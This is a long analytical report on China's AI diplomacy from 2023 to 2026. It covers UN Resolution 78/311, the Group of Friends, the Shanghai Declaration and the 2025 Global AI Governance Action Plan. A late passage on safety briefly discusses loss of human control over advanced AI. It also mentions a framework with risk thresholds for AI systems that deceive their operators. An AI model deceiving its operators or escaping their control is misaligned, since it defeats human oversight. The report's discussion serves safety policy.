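# China's AI diplomacy at the United Nations and the World AI Conference, 2024 to 2025

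## Where China's AI diplomacy stood before July 2024

In 2024 and 2025 the Chinese government tried to shape how the world governs artificial intelligence (AI). It worked through the United Nations General Assembly in New York, where every member state has a seat, and the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event that China hosts in Shanghai. The resulting texts have confusingly similar titles, so they are listed here by date.

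- 18 October 2023, Global AI Governance Initiative: President Xi Jinping announces a statement of principles on which the later texts build.
- 1 July 2024, Resolution 78/311: the General Assembly adopts, without a vote, a China-led text on helping countries build AI capacity.
- 4 July 2024, Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance: WAIC produces a general statement on developing AI, keeping it safe and governing it.
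- September 2024, Capacity-Building Action Plan: China lists the AI assistance that it pledges to give.
- Late 2024, Group of Friends: China and Zambia gather an informal group of UN member states to promote AI capacity-building.
- 26 July 2025, Global AI Governance Action Plan (below, the 2025 Action Plan): China uses WAIC to issue a 13-point programme for all countries, separate from its own pledges of 2024.
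- 26 July 2025, World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO): Premier Li Qiang proposes a new international body, whose founding agreement states sign in July 2026 and China ratifies that November.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued the same day, presented it as an extension of three earlier Chinese programmes, on development, security and civilization. The full text followed two days later. On 23 October, China's UN ambassador asked the Secretary-General to circulate it to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Every UN member therefore had the principles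 about eight months before the Assembly decided on China's AI resolution.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that anyone supplying AI products abroad should respect the receiving country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". It also states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China also wants AI knowledge shared and the technology made public on open-source terms, so that others may freely use and modify it.

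In the sharpest passage, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the most likely target is the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

The wording on the UN is more cautious. China supports discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but does not propose one.

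The Initiative also covers safety at some length. China calls for testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk, with stricter management of riskier uses. It asks developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable, keep AI under human control at all times, and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. The Initiative does not specify who would do the testing or what result should stop a system from going into use. It has no deadlines, budget or reporting duties, and as one government's statement of its position, it creates no obligations for anyone else.

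China's position was closer to what Western governments wanted than one might expect, according to Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*. Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, finds it largely consistent with the declaration from Britain's AI summit at Bletchley in November 2023, except that China opposes ideological divisions and stresses each country's own path of development. That seems right but incomplete, because the two texts also differ in vocabulary that matters in UN negotiations. The Initiative uses the phrase "rights and interests of humanity" and never "human rights", which appears more than once in the Bletchley text. Cai also suggests that the Initiative provides specific technical standards, but the text contains none.

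### Who was writing rules elsewhere

In May 2019, the 36 countries then in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries signed a set of AI principles. The signatories included the United States but not China, Agence Europe reported. The principles cover human rights and democratic values, transparency, security and accountability. The OECD describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI and now counts 47 adherents. A month later, China and the other members of the G20, a forum of large economies, adopted AI principles that the OECD describes as drawn from its own.

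China is not a member of the Group of Seven (G7), which consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. On 30 October 2023, twelve days after Xi's speech, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI, both produced through the Hiroshima AI Process. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) describes the code as voluntary. Both documents build on the OECD principles, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton in *G7 leaders' have agreed on Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct* (2024). Those principles, which 42 countries signed in 2019, had by then become the starting point for two other groups, and a government that had missed the first negotiation was at a disadvantage in the later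 ones.

Two days after the G7 statement, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and this time China took part. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union. It focuses on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and the serious or even catastrophic harm they might cause through misuse or loss of control. It mentions helping developing countries strengthen their AI capacity in only part of one sentence.

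China joined the talks at the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministerial statement, The Independent reported. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on the statement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Their plans included working out thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe.

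A good deal of the world was in none of these rooms. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel that the UN Secretary-General convened, counted who belonged to seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. The sample consisted of:

- the OECD and G20 principles of 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
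- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley and Seoul texts

Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 belonged to none of the seven initiatives, and seven states belonged to all of them. The panel found that 48 of 54 African states belonged to none, as did 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every state in the UN's Western European and Others group belonged to at least one.

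Seven countries are at the top partly because the sample includes a G7 statement, so only G7 members could have a perfect score. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it also depends on what the panel counted. The panel excluded purely regional initiatives and UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and did not count a country as a participant merely because the European Union or the African Union was one. The figure also predates the New Delhi summit of February 2026, where 88 countries and international organizations adopted a non-binding declaration that both the United States and China endorsed, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). TIME nonetheless described China as "all but absent" from the summit.

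China was not among the 118 countries left out of all seven initiatives on the panel's list. It belonged to two of them, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, so Chinese diplomats were partial insiders when they spoke up for excluded countries.

### Capacity-building, the subject China chose

The panel saw a second imbalance in that the major initiatives too seldom discussed subjects that mattered to the absent regions, such as access to computing power and AI capacity development. China took the opportunity to address these subjects.

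Capacity-building means help, such as training, infrastructure, technology transfer and policy advice, that lets a country develop, use and govern AI itself. At WAIC in July 2026, for example, Xi pledged that China would invite 5,000 people from developing countries to AI training over five years, as reported in Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. Such help is meant to narrow the AI divide, the gap between and within countries in access to AI and in the ability to build and use it. It is usually intended for the Global South, a loose name for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

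Western-led forums also discussed helping developing countries build AI capacity, but as a secondary theme. Ministers in Seoul, for instance, committed to promoting AI education through capacity-building and recognized a need for joint research and talent development with developing countries. But Britain and South Korea had called their meetings mainly to discuss safety, and most developing countries did not attend.

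### What a General Assembly resolution can do

All of these countries are represented at the General Assembly, which is a clear example of multilateral governance, in which only states decide. Only a member state or the Assembly's president can submit a draft resolution, and AI companies have no vote. Multi-stakeholder governance also includes companies, researchers and civil society. The panel that produced the count of 118 worked roughly this way. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* describes 39 experts from 33 countries and several sectors, each serving in a personal capacity. China's Initiative allows for both models. It welcomes companies, research institutes and individuals into the discussion, and places any new institution within the UN framework.

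One state, the main sponsor, usually starts a resolution by writing the draft and inviting others to show strong public support by co-sponsoring it. *Action Phase*, a United Nations guide to the procedure, explains that the sponsors own the draft. Other delegations can negotiate the wording, but only the sponsors can change it until the General Assembly takes up the text for decision, which gives the state that moves first an advantage.

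Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make recommendations, and a state that ignores one breaks no legal obligation. Only Security Council resolutions can bind member states. Assembly resolutions do have some force within the UN, because each one is a mandate for the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, according to UNITAR, the UN's training institute. A resolution can therefore require UN officials to write a report.

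Roughly 80 percent of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, meaning without a vote. A request for a vote from any one of the 193 members is enough to prevent consensus. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* distinguishes consensus from unanimity, because states may let a text through while keeping reservations about parts of it, and may explain those reservations in the meeting. Chinese Premier Li Qiang blurred this distinction in Shanghai three days after the Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, when he called the adoption unanimous, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024).

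Adoption without a vote is good evidence that no delegation found a text intolerable, but rather weak evidence of enthusiasm. Since a single delegation can block consensus, sponsors tend to drop whatever others find hardest to accept in order to secure it. Language as pointed as the Initiative's attack on "unilateral coercive measures" would be an obvious candidate for removal.

### The World AI Conference and the weight of its declarations

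In Shanghai, China could decide who attended and what the meeting covered without such bargaining. But WAIC began as a way to develop AI in China, rather than as a diplomatic forum. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces it to China's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai's own plan for 2019 to 2021 treated the conference as a platform for attracting global resources.

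The first World AI Conference, in September 2018, brought together more than 200 companies, along with experts and entrepreneurs from nearly 40 countries and regions. USITO's *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018) lists the hosts as economic, technology and internet ministries and agencies, two scientific academies and the city government, but not the Foreign Ministry. Xi sent a letter that already called for international cooperation on the legal, security, employment and ethical questions that AI raises. Li Qiang, then the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai, read it aloud, according to the China Daily reporter He (2018) in *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world*. Most of the other speakers came from industry. The best-remembered session of the early years is probably the 2019 debate between Jack Ma of Alibaba and Elon Musk.

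In 2024, the organizers paired the trade event with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The Foreign Ministry was now listed first among the hosts, according to *WAIC 2024* (2024), an account by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, whose director general attended. Li Qiang returned as premier to open the conference. He made three suggestions, on cooperation in innovation, closing the digital divide and joint governance, and the Shanghai Declaration came out the same day. He came back in July 2025 to propose WAICO, as reported in China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi first attended in 2026, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026). The trade exhibition continued, and more than 1,100 companies showed products that year.

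A declaration from a conference like this has less formal standing than a General Assembly resolution, though neither is binding. The Department of Justice Canada defines a declaration as a generally non-binding instrument that may carry political or moral force and that states do not sign or ratify. InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties, defines it as a formal statement of aspirations issued by a meeting. A conference lacks the Assembly's fixed membership of 193 states, no article of the UN Charter provides for its decisions, and its declaration gives the UN's staff no instructions. Unless the organizers publish a list of supporters, it can be unclear which governments have agreed to the declaration.

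A treaty is legally binding, and a state joins it in two steps. The state first signs to show that it intends to join, then ratifies the treaty after approval at home, accepting its obligations as law. Of the texts listed at the start, only WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty.

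## The UN resolution on AI capacity-building and the Group of Friends

### What Resolution 78/311 asks for

UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is five pages long. It opens with a preamble of reasons and principles, followed by fifteen numbered "operative" paragraphs that contain the requests.

The preamble limits the resolution to civilian AI, which kept arms control out of the negotiation. On the day of adoption, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that military AI also mattered and that China broadly supported other countries' idea of a separate resolution on it (Lederer, Associated Press, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

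The main requests are these:

- Finance: the Assembly encourages the international community to give developing countries more money and technical assistance for capacity-building, and encourages states to invest in it themselves.
- Training and research: it encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to offer more courses, policy exchanges, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres.
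- Technology transfer: it encourages the same countries to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so an owner who dislikes the terms can decline.
- Business environment: it calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.
- Role of the UN: it supports a central, coordinating role for the UN in international development cooperation.
- Report: it requests that the Secretary-General report on the particular challenges that developing countries face in building AI capacity, with recommendations, at the session that opened in September 2025.

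The resolution gives the UN a central role only in development cooperation, which is mostly aid. This is narrower than the central role in AI governance that Fu said China wanted to highlight.

Like any Assembly resolution, this one is not binding on governments. Six of its 15 paragraphs call for action and five encourage it. The firmest wording is in a paragraph that "resolves" to bridge the AI divide, but it sets no date. The Assembly created no fund or new body and specified no sum of money. UN agencies are to help within their existing mandates and resources. The only real instruction is the request to the Secretary-General, which he must carry out "within existing resources, processes and documents".

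### What China took from the American resolution

The General Assembly had adopted its first AI resolution, 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 21 March 2024. The United States led the resolution and China co-sponsored it, which Axios' *Scoop* (2024) called a win for American diplomats. It differs from the capacity-building resolution mainly in emphasis.

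| Subject | Resolution 78/265 (US-led) | Resolution 78/311 (China-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development | Help developing countries build AI capacity |
| Human rights | Calls on states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Insists on respect for human rights, but does not ask states to stop using any system |
| Safety | Lists measures such as testing before deployment, incident reporting and labels on AI-generated content | Mentions risks in general terms and lists no tests |
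| Developing countries | Mainly one operative paragraph, with seven sub-points | The subject of most operative paragraphs |

China took much of its wording from the American text. Resolution 78/311 repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and much of its definition, including the list of stages in an AI system's life from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". In both resolutions, the first operative paragraph resolves to bridge AI and other digital divides between and within countries. Both also specify that technology transfer be on mutually agreed terms.

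The borrowed wording matters most on human rights. China had avoided the term in its own Global AI Governance Initiative, but Resolution 78/311 uses it in the preamble and in two operative paragraphs. This was probably a minor concession, because China had accepted stronger language in March and a sponsor has less to negotiate when it reuses words every delegation has already agreed to. The resolution drops some of the American wording, such as "privacy preserving" in the definition.

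### The co-sponsors and the business-environment clause

China held four rounds of consultations with member states and also held bilateral talks, according to *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a Xinhua report in China Daily. Fu then presented the draft on behalf of 18 other countries, among them Brazil, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Zambia. It had more than 140 co-sponsors by the time it was adopted. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later gave the number as 143.

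The United States was one of the co-sponsors. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, called it a last-minute addition and that December again counted it among the 143 co-sponsors. Lederer's account is consistent with this. She reports American support, though without using the word "co-sponsor", and quotes Fu thanking the United States for its "positive role" in the process.

Fu did, however, criticize American economic policy. Ten days before the resolution's adoption, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu called on the United States to lift its sanctions and tied his complaint to the resolution by saying that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

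The same reading easily covers export controls. If American companies are allowed to sell their most advanced chips to some countries but not to China, a Chinese diplomat can call the business environment discriminatory. The preamble also expresses concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. This passage may be all that remains of the Initiative's attack on "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase the resolution does not use.

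The United States' reasons for accepting the clause can only be inferred, but it had little to lose. The resolution names no country and does not mention chips or export rules. American officials had justified the chip controls mainly by the military uses of advanced AI, so they could argue that a resolution on civilian AI did not concern the controls. They could also cite the clause against China's treatment of foreign technology companies.

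Refusing to support China's resolution would also have been awkward for the United States, because the text was about helping poorer countries and China had co-sponsored the American resolution three months earlier. A later US administration rejected centralized AI governance altogether, so US support in 2024 is weak evidence of a lasting agreement with China.

### The pledges of September 2024 and what China delivered

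At a meeting on the edge of the General Assembly that September, China moved from asking others for help to promising its own. Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, announced the Capacity-Building Action Plan, with ten actions in five areas:

- developing AI and digital infrastructure with other countries
- cooperating on AI models and their use in industry, including through open-source communities
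- training people from developing countries
- developing language resources and data infrastructure
- sharing policies and technical practice on testing, certifying and regulating AI

Most of this is hard to check, because Wang typically said that China was "ready to" cooperate and gave no budget. The exception is his promise to hold ten training workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

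China and the UN Secretariat had already hosted the first in Shanghai in early September 2024, and Wang said that nearly 40 countries took part. The Foreign Ministry held another at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 12 to 17 May 2025, with 37 participants from 35 developing countries, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

The newsletter lists the Beijing workshop as the second. But six days before it opened, Fu said China had already held two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, with more than 180 participants from over 40 countries, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN*. He was probably counting another event in Beijing.

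These accounts confirm two, possibly three, of the ten workshops China promised. China may well have held the rest, but in June 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organization, described China's record as including only "several" workshops and said that China had launched more programmes since the start of the year.

The government published its own progress report on the Action Plan in October 2026. When asked about it, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had kept its word over the two years (卢, 2026, *外交部：欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径*). His quoted remarks do not include the number of workshops held or people trained. Attendance figures would be only a limited measure of capacity-building, since they do not show what participants were able to do once they got home.

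In July 2026, after the deadline for the ten workshops had passed, Xi made a larger pledge of 5,000 places over five years. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the places as opportunities in AI training and seminar programmes. The pledge averages 1,000 places a year, enough to fill about 27 workshops the size of the one at Tsinghua. That would be a large increase, although a place on a six-day workshop may count the same as a place on a much longer course.

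Danil Kerimi, vice-chair of an oversight committee at the UN's intellectual property agency, welcomed the pledge but called it "a real number that will have to be met" (quoted in Wu, 2026). Nobody can say until 2031 whether China has met it.

Xi also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for early weather warnings, Fortune (2026) reported. China handed over a version of the tool to at least one country, Djibouti, during the conference where Xi spoke, according to a Xinhua article carried in 千龙网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之四* (2026).

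### The Group of Friends

Wang had also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. China and Zambia co-chaired its first meeting at UN headquarters on 3 December 2024. Representatives of more than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*.

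The Group met again on 6 May 2025, with more than 70 countries attending. These figures measure attendance, which does not necessarily imply membership, so it would be wrong to call the Group an alliance of 80 states, especially one that includes the United States.

The Group has produced modest results. Fu told the second meeting that China and Zambia had surveyed UN members and international organizations on what they wanted from the Group. The two chairs planned to use the answers to organize regular policy exchanges, knowledge sharing and cooperation. AI Safety in China judged at the time that "more specific implementation details remain sparse", a remark that also covered the workshops and the Action Plan.

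The Group also gave China a regular occasion to present its view of who should govern AI. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* notes that Fu based the Group's work on Xi's Initiative and spoke of "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism". It interprets these terms as a way for China to promote state-centred regulation over norms built on individual rights or Western leadership. This is a plausible account of China's motives, but Zambia's stated reasons were more practical. Its representative wanted the Group to help bridge the AI divide and support the UN's role.

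### The Global Digital Compact, the scientific panel and the global dialogue

Resolution 78/311 referred to the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN members on digital cooperation, which the General Assembly later adopted in September 2024. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the Compact was adopted "with the full support of China".

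China's resolution, 78/311, was probably not the source of the Compact's passages on AI and capacity-building. *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (Correa, 2024) refers to a draft of the Compact dated 26 June 2024, five days before the Assembly adopted the resolution. That draft already covered AI in paragraphs 49 to 62.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert panel that had counted 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives, also influenced the Compact. Many of its recommendations went into the text, according to United Nations remarks from that September. The panel's members included Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, though they served in a personal capacity. The resolution most likely added weight to ideas already in the draft.

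On 2 July 2025, Guterres published a report on options for financing AI capacity-building through voluntary contributions, so that every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, member states had requested it in paragraph 63 of the Compact. The report is easy to confuse with the one the Assembly requested in Resolution 78/311, on developing countries' challenges, but it does not show that he answered that separate request. The Assembly's request had to fit within existing documents, so he could also answer it in a report on another subject.

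Governments had also agreed in the Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel, which assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Governments and other participants held the first session of the dialogue in Geneva later that month, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

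That same July, a UN-promoted network of AI capacity-building centres opened in Geneva. The Advisory Body had recommended such a network, and Resolution 78/311 had encouraged states to set up centres of this kind. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai is a founding member, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

China has publicly backed these processes. According to China's account of its talks with Britain in May 2025, both governments supported advancing the Compact, with an emphasis on capacity-building. China's 2025 Action Plan endorsed the UN processes. The chair's statement from the 2026 World AI Conference also endorsed them, naming both the scientific panel and the dialogue. These statements show China's support, but they are poor evidence of what its diplomats asked for or gave up in negotiating the details.

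### A declaration without money

Critics can fairly call Resolution 78/311 declaratory and unfunded. Correa, who directs the South Centre, a research organization of developing countries, considers the resolution a significant step but writes that including all countries in AI cooperation would take substantial investment. He also expects conflicting national interests to hinder that cooperation. He credits the resolution with calling for common standards and for frameworks against cyberattacks, but the text calls for neither.

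Two years after the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Guterres told the World AI Conference that hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment were going into AI while many developing countries received "just a trickle", according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). The resolution could hardly have changed that by itself, but China, its sponsor, could have afforded to attach a sum of money to its own pledges.

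Defenders reply that the resolution put developing countries' needs on the UN's agenda. Wang presented the 143 co-sponsors as proof of how much these countries wanted to take part in developing and governing AI. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, said in 2026 that China's initiatives had strengthened AI capacity-building, particularly for the Global South.

The claim is somewhat overstated, because the American resolution had already addressed the AI divide in its first operative paragraph. But China devoted a whole resolution to capacity-building, then kept diplomats' attention on it with an action plan and a group that met in New York. That attention had some value for countries outside most other AI forums, even though the UN's 2025 financing proposals still depended on voluntary contributions.

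## The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and the Action Plan of 2025

China had to negotiate the wording of its UN resolution with other delegations, but it had more control over the general statements on AI issued at WAIC in July 2024 and July 2025. Those statements are therefore probably a better guide to what the Chinese government itself wanted. The second builds on the first and is somewhat more detailed.

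### Who issued the texts

Neither text lists signatories. Many of the Declaration's sentences begin with phrases such as "we agree", "we will" and "we decide", which suggest that it has signatories, but the version in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) does not define "we".

Chinese accounts differ on who issued the Declaration. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) credits the conference. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) says the event "adopted" it, which suggests that the participants agreed to it in some way. In the same newspaper, Wang and Shi (2024) wrote in *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* that the city had released it. Zhu (2024), in *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, described it as representing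 China's stance, which may be the best description. Thome later referred to "signatories", but the Declaration names none. About 1,000 people attended the opening ceremony, among them Brazil's chief justice, and there is no sign that their governments approved the text.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes the plan to the conference and also lists no supporting states. China hosted a ministerial meeting at the conference with more than 30 other countries and international organizations, but it produced no immediate outputs, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. Concordia AI considered the plan's practical impact uncertain, partly because the central government had not issued it directly.

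Four days later, however, the government endorsed the plan. China's UN ambassador, Fu (2025), in *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document. China had done the same with its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. Circulation does not involve a vote, and neither text binds anyone, including China.

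### The five parts of the Declaration

The Declaration covers these subjects:

- Development: countries should have "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" in developing and using AI. Suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to and respect their "religious and cultural traditions and values".
- Safety: governments should protect personal data, test AI according to its level of risk, and combat disinformation, hacking and terrorist uses of AI.
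- Governance system: the world needs a global mechanism for governing AI, with the UN as "the main channel" and more say for developing countries.
- Public participation and education: consultations and surveys should "include the public in decision-making on AI", and people should learn more about AI and its risks.
- Quality of life: AI should serve healthcare, education, care for the elderly and environmental protection.

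Cai, the Fudan professor who had compared China's Initiative with the Bletchley Declaration, describes the Shanghai text as extending and implementing the Initiative. The text does extend the Initiative, but the concrete strategies she credits it with are hard to find. The part on public participation, for example, does not specify which decisions the public should influence. Chinese regulators already invited public comments on draft AI rules, so they may have had to change little to meet the commitment.

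On trade, the Declaration is milder than the Initiative. It omits the Initiative's attacks on "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", and contains only a promise to "avoid technical barriers" and a line opposing "discriminatory and exclusive data training", a phrase it does not define.

Neither the Declaration nor the 2025 Action Plan contains the term "human rights". China had accepted the term in its UN resolution only three days before the Declaration came out, so the omission suggests that it uses the term when it needs other countries' consent and omits it otherwise. The term was still acceptable at the 2024 conference, where guidelines on humanoid robots released at a smaller forum stressed the protection of human rights, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024).

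### The 13 points of the Action Plan

The 2025 Action Plan covers more ground:

- Infrastructure and industry (points 1 to 4): build clean power, networks, data centres and computing power faster, and use AI more widely, from manufacturing to poverty relief.
- Open source (point 5): form cross-border developer communities, write safety guidelines for them and share technical documentation.
- Data (point 6): let data flow freely within the law, explore a global platform for sharing it, protect privacy and make training data more diverse.
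- Energy (point 7): agree on standards for how efficiently AI uses energy and water, and promote low-power chips.
- Standards (point 8): develop technical standards through bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), with help from industry.
- Public-sector use (point 9): have governments take the lead in using reliable AI in healthcare, education and transport, and regularly assess its safety.
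- Safety (point 10): assess risks, test systems, trace misuse and prepare for emergencies.
- UN processes (point 11): carry out the Global Digital Compact and support two new UN bodies on AI.
- Capacity-building (point 12): encourage leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets.
- Companies and researchers (point 13): create places where they can exchange experience with one another and with governments.

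The Action Plan's biggest addition is open source, which the Declaration does not mention. The likely reason is that China had more to offer by then. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a capable, low-cost model that anyone could download. The 2025 conference also produced a separate initiative on open-source cooperation, which stresses respect for intellectual property, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). The Action Plan supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology resources and does not define the term, so each government can decide what to hold back.

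Very little in the plan is specific enough to check. Many sentences begin with "we need to", followed by a verb such as "explore", "promote" or "support". The plan has no budget or timetable, and hardly any task has a named government or agency responsible for it. The proposals for energy and water standards and a data-sharing platform are better than most, because one could check whether the standards and the platform exist. The Declaration contains even fewer proposals of this kind.

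The Action Plan is more precise about the UN than the Declaration, which supports the UN as the main channel only in general terms. The plan calls for the "early operation" of the planned UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from a Fudan University centre, argues that global governance has been moving from principles to institutions and projects since the Action Plan. That describes the sequence fairly, but the plan deserves little credit for the two UN bodies, because governments had already agreed on them in 2024.

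The Action Plan gives companies and researchers a larger role than the Declaration did. The Declaration encourages them to "play their due roles" and suggests that industry write rules for itself. The Action Plan devotes a whole point to them, under the heading of "multi-stakeholder" governance, and calls for industry to help speed up work on technical standards. But it gives them no share in decisions, because point 11 describes the digital governance system that China wants as "multilateral". Together, the two points leave companies and researchers as advisers and project partners.

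### Safety and loss of control

The 2025 text goes further on most safety measures, but not on human control.

| Subject | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Each country sets up a testing and assessment system | A risk testing system, plus platforms on which countries recognize one another's safety assessments |
| Risk tiers | Assessment "based on AI risk levels" | "Categorized and tiered management approaches" |
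| Traceability | AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace | Systems for tracing AI services, to prevent misuse |
| Emergency response | No provision | Shared information about risks and threats, and emergency response |
| Human control | "Human decision-making and supervision" | "Controllability" as a general aim |

Neither text mentions loss of control, the danger that people could no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned of this danger, and the Initiative had called for AI to stay under human control at all times. By 2025 only the word "controllability" was left, which could equally mean that a product is reliable or that a government can supervise it.

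Chinese officials were aware of the subject. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that in 2024 a Chinese standards body issued an AI Safety Governance Framework for domestic use that dealt substantially with the risks of the most advanced models. The difference may be because the conference texts were mainly addressed to other countries, many of which cared more about getting access to AI.

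Concordia AI saw progress in the 2025 plan. It read the provisions on joint testing and emergency response as strong support for international safety measures. It also noted that the parts on open source and capacity-building now addressed safety, through guidelines for developer communities and the mutual recognition of tests. Countries that accept one another's results need not repeat every test, which would matter most to governments that cannot afford to test advanced models themselves. However, Concordia AI found no publicly identified government body to carry out the plan and no clear mechanism for doing so.

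The plan also sets no thresholds, meaning levels of risk or capability at which a developer would have to stop or add safeguards, and it has no procedure for verifying that anyone has followed it. A country could carry out a "timely risk assessment", find a serious danger and release the model anyway without departing from the text.

The day before, on 25 July, a group of scientists had proposed stricter provisions in the Shanghai Consensus, released at the end of a meeting in Shanghai. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. They wanted developers to undergo outside assessment before deploying a model, and to inform the authorities if it reached a dangerous capability, such as being able to help non-experts make biochemical weapons. They also called for red lines that others could verify and an international body to coordinate the work, according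 to Geopolitechs (2025). The Action Plan calls for testing, which is a weaker version of the outside assessment they wanted, and includes nothing on red lines.

Some of the more specific work at the conference came from laboratories and companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their operators. An accompanying report tested 18 large models for signs of these dangers. Five more Chinese companies joined the 17 that had already signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, although Concordia AI found their published accounts of what they were doing rather generic. Judging Chinese thinking on safety by the Action Plan alone would underestimate it, but these documents, like the plan, did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

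### Li Qiang's proposals

Premier Li Qiang opened both conferences with three proposals, which changed little between the two years. In 2024 they covered innovation, the digital divide and governance. Li called for free trade in equipment and stable supply chains, presumably a complaint about American export controls. He also wanted cheap AI services for small businesses and the general public, and an international mechanism in which every country could take part.

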